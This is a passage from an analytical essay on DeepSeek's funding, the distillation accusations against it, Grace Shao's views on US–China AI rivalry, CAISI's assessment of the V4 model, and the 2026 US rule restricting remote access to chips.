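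Liang gave up very little power in the fundraising. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) reported that most of the investors put their money into a partnership he manages, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reported that he kept full voting control. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. That is consistent with Liang's position in 2024, when he said he had no plans to raise money "in the short term" but never ruled it out.

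Accounts of Liang's meeting with investors differ in emphasis. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent. In the leaked transcript, Liang also says that DeepSeek, unlike the research laboratory Bell Labs, has to make money to survive. Asked to choose between research and the capital markets, he answers, "we want it all". He hopes for a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers that year, and says that if technical progress stopped, selling access to the models could support a listed company.

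In July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more and reported that the company was considering a Shanghai listing in 2027. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek was also preparing a second funding round, but suspended it later that month after remarks attributed to Liang about Chinese and American AI went viral. Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that by October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support.

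DeepSeek was an exception to Shao's account when she gave it in July 2025, but has become less of one since. It now sells in earnest, though Liang treats revenue as a way to pay for the research. Most founders couldn't insist on putting research first, but Liang can because he supplied 40% of the money and holds all the votes.

### Does DeepSeek merely copy?

Shao told Biyi that when interviewers ask whether DeepSeek just copies, she answers that Chinese founders born in the 1980s grew up in relative comfort, which allowed them to dream, and that passion for technology drives them. Liang said something similar in 2023, when he told Waves that innovation is expensive and wasteful and can happen only once an economy is sufficiently developed. But Shao's answer is about founders' motives, which don't rule out copying.

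The company's methods are better evidence, because competitors don't usually adopt designs from a company that has only copied theirs. Waves reported that a former OpenAI employee had applied the training set-up in DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models. Wang told Shao in 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had an architecture very similar to DeepSeek's, that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 had adopted many of DeepSeek's components, and that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method had become the most widely used in the industry. Wang is enthusiastic about open models and may exaggerate the last point.

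Most of the people behind this work seem to have trained in China. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers had no affiliation outside China. Liang said in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Shao makes the same point in her March post, but she has him saying that China may lack the top 50 AI engineers but can easily find the top 500. He was less confident in the 2024 interview, where he said the top 50 might not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". The Hoover figures are evidence against the idea that returning employees brought DeepSeek's methods from American labs, but they can't show where its training data came from.

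American companies complain about the data. In January 2025, soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, accusing DeepSeek of "free-riding", according to Bouchard's *AI Distillation Explained*. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026).

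DeepSeek's published answer to OpenAI is in its revised R1 paper. DeepSeek concedes there that text from OpenAI's models in the web pages it collected had some influence, but denies using such text intentionally in the last phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't check that denial without the data.

According to the website Dear Hueman, Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, which makes DeepSeek's share less than 1%. According to a reader of Lambert's newsletter, Lambert considered DeepSeek's use negligible.

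Whether 150,000 exchanges is negligible depends on the stage of training. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But the set DeepSeek used to train R1 had only about 800,000 worked examples, and 150,000 good answers from a stronger model would add substantially to a set that size. This comparison is only about scale, and an accusation made in February 2026 doesn't show that Claude's answers went into R1, which came out a year earlier.

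A lab can easily use original methods and distillation in the same model because they concern different parts of the work. The architecture determines how much computation and memory each token needs, and the training algorithm determines how the parameters change after a good or bad attempt. Distillation supplies examples from another model to imitate, and a lab can use them to train an architecture it invented.

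R1-Zero is the hardest of DeepSeek's results to explain as copying, because it wasn't trained to imitate another model's reasoning. OpenAI had also kept its method for o1 secret, and Wang recalled that outside researchers were still guessing at it when DeepSeek published a method that worked. But R1-Zero started from V3's base model, whose training data included some text from OpenAI's models, and that text could have helped. Liang never claimed that DeepSeek started from nothing, and in 2023 he said the company would replicate GPT-4 and study its mysteries at the same time.

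Shao is right to reject "merely", but she has said less about the distillation charge. When the host of Analyse Asia said in July 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled heavily from Claude, OpenAI's models and Qwen, she talked about ByteDance instead. (He may have reversed the relationship with Qwen, since DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on R1's outputs.) She addressed the accusations in the May 2026 podcast, where she asked Wang about them and concluded that the rules were "murky".

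The rules on distillation are unsettled in some respects. Wang argued that nobody should own machine-generated text, and said DeepSeek had told him it chose the MIT licence for R1 so that others could distil it. DeepSeek at least lets competitors do what it is accused of doing. But Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts and broken terms of service, and doubts about who owns a model's output don't excuse using a false identity to get it.

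## How did she interpret the reaction in China and the United States?

Shao thinks R1 greatly benefited Chinese technology companies, and that the talk of an arms race that followed helped no one. She explained both views most fully in her July 2025 Analyse Asia interview, after politicians in China and the United States had already responded to DeepSeek.

### From Zhongnanhai to Congress

According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025, and Liang then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on a draft of the government's work report. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The others included bankers, robotics experts and a champion gymnast. R1 had been public for only a few hours, so it can't have been the reason officials invited him. DeepSeek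 therefore already had some standing in Beijing a week before the stock market reacted.

On 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a joint venture to build at least $100 billion of computing infrastructure, and perhaps $500 billion over four years. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, and President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. On 17 February President Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies, including Liang, Jack Ma and Tencent's Pony Ma. On 8 April the House science committee held the hearing on DeepSeek where Stoyanovich testified.

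Shao's closest dated remarks on the rivalry come from a talk at Tsinghua University on 25 March. Guery (2025) reports in *AI and the quiet rise of China as a global innovator* that she credited the United States with the lead in chip design and China with an "underrated advantage in actually putting AI to work", in factories, hospitals and supply chains. The article also says that China has overcome American bans on technology transfer, but that is the reporter's wording. Neither the article nor the undated press comments on her website include remarks by her on Stargate, Trump or export controls, so her view of American policy in early 2025 is unclear.

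### The end of a bad period

Shao told Analyse Asia that Chinese internet companies struggled from 2022 to 2024. She listed antitrust investigations, worries about data security, the delisting of the ride-hailing company Didi and falling prices for Chinese shares traded in America. Companies cut staff and capped salaries after the pandemic, and American investment firms pulled out. Executives stopped speaking publicly because attention tended to bring trouble. After R1 they could discuss their research again, and foreign reporters had something to write about besides geopolitics and weak consumer spending.

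Chinese coverage from that January supports her account of the mood. ChinaTalk quoted China Daily describing a "historical moment" and the head of the studio behind the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* describing an achievement that shapes the nation's destiny.

Her explanation of the recovery is less certain. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Matt Sheehan dated the government's crackdown on technology companies to 2020–2022. He thought ChatGPT had helped to end it, because Beijing had believed it was level with the United States in AI or even ahead, discovered in late 2022 that it wasn't, and regulated generative AI less strictly as a result. DeepSeek emerged in that more lenient period, so R1 was partly a product of the government's change of policy. The two accounts are compatible if share prices and morale were slower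 to recover than policy was to change. Xi's February meeting also complicates her explanation, because an executive deciding whether to speak in public would probably care at least as much about a signal from Xi as about foreign newspapers.

Sheehan also warned that a more confident government might return to heavier control. DeepSeek's success brought it political pressure. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) argued that people expected the company, more than any other lab, to prove the worth of Chinese-made chips. In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek lost money and staff because of this expectation, which probably also led to a failed training run in 2025.

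Shao also told the South China Morning Post that before R1, many start-ups had been turning to consumer apps, following how companies made money from the mobile internet. She added that strong models remain the industry's foundation. The newspaper itself concluded that start-ups were now trying to catch up with DeepSeek's models. Later evidence supports this. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. R1 may not have caused all of this, since Moonshot was building models well before its release.

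She said many start-ups "weren't getting much funding" before R1, and that only the big technology companies were backing them, but that backing was substantial. In early 2024 Alibaba led rounds of about $1 billion for Moonshot and $600 million for MiniMax. Alibaba's role fits her account, but Zhipu also found money elsewhere. It already had a Saudi fund among its investors and announced another 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) that December. Her claim is stronger as a comparison with America. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

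### WeChat and the carmakers

Shao calls Tencent's decision to put DeepSeek into WeChat a pivotal moment for consumer AI in China. WeChat's users already spend their day typing into chat boxes, so talking to a chatbot there comes naturally, while people scrolling through videos on ByteDance's Douyin have little reason to talk to one. WeChat also holds articles and videos that people can't find by searching elsewhere. Shao told Analyse Asia that with WeChat's 1.2 billion users, it was "game over on the consumer end".

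The contest among China's chatbots was still open. By the time DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, ByteDance's Doubao had become the country's most-downloaded chatbot, according to ChinaTalk, although downloads undercount a chatbot built into an app that nearly everyone already has. Shao also misremembered a detail when she said the WeChat team had skipped over Yuanbao, which she called Tencent's language model. Yuanbao is the chatbot to which Tencent had first added R1.

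Carmakers could use DeepSeek without building their own model. Shao told Rest of World that China's leading electric-car companies had "all their ducks in a row", with batteries and robotics already in place, and that DeepSeek would help them to excel. Foreign carmakers can download the same model, so her argument is really that any lasting advantage must come from the rest of the supply chain. That makes DeepSeek less important than the headlines about its spread through cars, phones and hospitals suggested.

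### Is there an arms race?

Shao's main point to Analyse Asia was that "this is not an arms race". She argued that people, knowledge and technology move between countries too easily for borders to hold back digital development, and that business leaders in China and the United States often just want to advance society and build profitable companies. She doesn't think the Chinese government's vision of AI differs much from anyone else's, though she acknowledges that it includes military uses. She called the China-versus-US narrative unproductive and asked whether people should instead be working together on a technology that could endanger the next generation. In a Substack post quoted by AFP, she wrote that it was too early for a "definitive conclusion on who is 'winning'".

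Shao's advice is stronger than her description of AI as a technology that borders can't contain. In the same interview, she explained that American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had helped push the start-up Manus to Singapore. Other founders play down their Chinese origins to raise money and win customers, which publicists call a "China shedding strategy". Borders plainly mattered to those companies. She had also told the students at Tsinghua that "parallel AI universes" were emerging, which is hard to reconcile with her description.

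In Sheehan's more careful description, the two countries were already racing in many ways, but nobody had settled what the race was for. The goal might be the single most powerful model, perhaps AGI, or cheap and useful models that people everywhere adopt. His colleague Sam Winter-Levy expected R1 to intensify the rivalry, but his conclusion was close to Shao's. He said neither country was likely to keep a monopoly on very powerful AI, so people should start thinking about how several powers can live with it peacefully. Rivals can cooperate on safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while building them. Shao didn't say what form an agreement on AI might take.

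### The case that chips decide

The day after the sell-off, Winter-Levy argued that if computing power determines who leads, export controls can change the outcome, and a government has a reason to treat AI as a race. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, generate more data and serve more users. DeepSeek's methods would almost certainly achieve more with more chips, as Liang believed. Supplying billions of people with AI also takes far more computing than training one impressive model.

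Winter-Levy also did not consider R1 a fair test of the controls. DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal, and the rules had little effect before October 2023. American companies were only starting to install Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which the rules kept from China, so the gap might reopen. He accepted that R1 cast doubt on the hope of preventing China from training any highly capable model, but thought the more modest claim that controls slow China down still held.

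Chinese specialists said something similar at a private meeting of dozens of researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, according to notes translated by ChinaTalk. They estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of a pioneer's computing, because the pioneer also uses computing on approaches that fail. If so, R1 was cheap partly because OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible, and a lab that wants to lead can't save money that way. Participants estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, thought it might do better with 100,000 or more, and concluded that "no company has enough" in the long run.

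Critics of the controls can reply that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient, as Sheehan thought likely. Some people at the January meeting added that a field becomes highly competitive when China breaks into it despite American efforts to keep it out. But a chip shortage can make a company more efficient and still slow it down.

### V4 arrives quietly

DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1, in late April 2026. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations contrasted the "more muted reaction" to V4 with the alarm of January 2025. DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, while CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

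CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It estimated one number for each model's ability and another for each task's difficulty, so that the chance of success depends on the difference:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rated the models' ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

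The gap varied by subject. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics competition, but 44% to its 78% on a private software test. On DeepSeek's published benchmarks, V4 appeared to be about two months behind American models. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. CAISI also found that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

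An eight-month gap isn't clearly worse than before. R1 matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, but that comparison was mainly about reasoning, and the general gap was three to nine months according to notes from the January 2025 meeting. China has stayed close without catching up, which is roughly consistent with Winter-Levy's modest claim. The quiet reception also fits Shao's remark that DeepSeek was not an anomaly. Moonshot and Zhipu had models about as good as V4, so another strong Chinese release was no longer a shock.

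It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from chips. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing limited how many people could use V4 Pro, the larger version, until Huawei shipped more of its new Ascend chips. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 in 2026, which ChinaTalk equated with one week of American production after adjusting for quality. But Chinese reporters also described the departure of core researchers, a slow move from Nvidia's systems to Huawei's and disagreements inside DeepSeek about training. McGuire, who thinks the controls are working, repeated American officials' assertion that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. If that is true, DeepSeek badly needed the chips, and the controls failed to stop the company from getting them.

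Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council, took a position closer to Shao's in her talk at Tsinghua. He argued that the most important contest is over adoption, where a cheap, open and good-enough model can beat the best one, especially in poorer countries. But adoption also depends on chips. Although anyone can download V4, running it takes hardware, and Chinese companies are short of it. This weakens the contrast Shao drew between America's strength in chips and China's in putting AI to work.

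### Closing the overseas route

McGuire wrote in April that closing the loopholes in the controls would let the United States build a lead of years instead of months. The biggest loophole was rental, which let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule against this in mid-November. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing.

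Cornelißen (2026) explained in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that under the rule, suppliers need a licence if a data centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing than about 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported training R1 on 512 H800s, which would fall below the limit, and V3 on 2,048. If an H800 does about as much work as an H100, 750 chips would take about 155 days to train V3 instead of 57. A lab could still rent enough computing in one place to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work, but leading models have since grown. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is building one with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3.

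People familiar with the Chinese labs' plans told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release that model, GLM-5.5, in November, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times on 26 November. They said better American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas computing entirely. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data-centre plans abroad, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

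DeepSeek was rationing its service that month. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) described reports that the company was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users. The shortage goes back to at least April, so the rule can't be the only cause.

Unnamed people estimated the delays when the rule was a week old, and Z.ai was already late before the rule took effect. Chinese labs are also economising again. The same week, Z.ai released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times larger. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) thought the restrictions would give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

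Even so, Moonshot's estimate would make little sense if computing power were unimportant, and it counts against Shao's argument about borders. Papers, researchers and model weights cross borders easily, but advanced chips come from very few suppliers, and Chinese labs could rent them abroad freely only while Washington allowed it. Her call for cooperation on safety doesn't depend on that argument, because governments can negotiate while they compete. Trump left for Asia on the day the administration issued the rule, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year.
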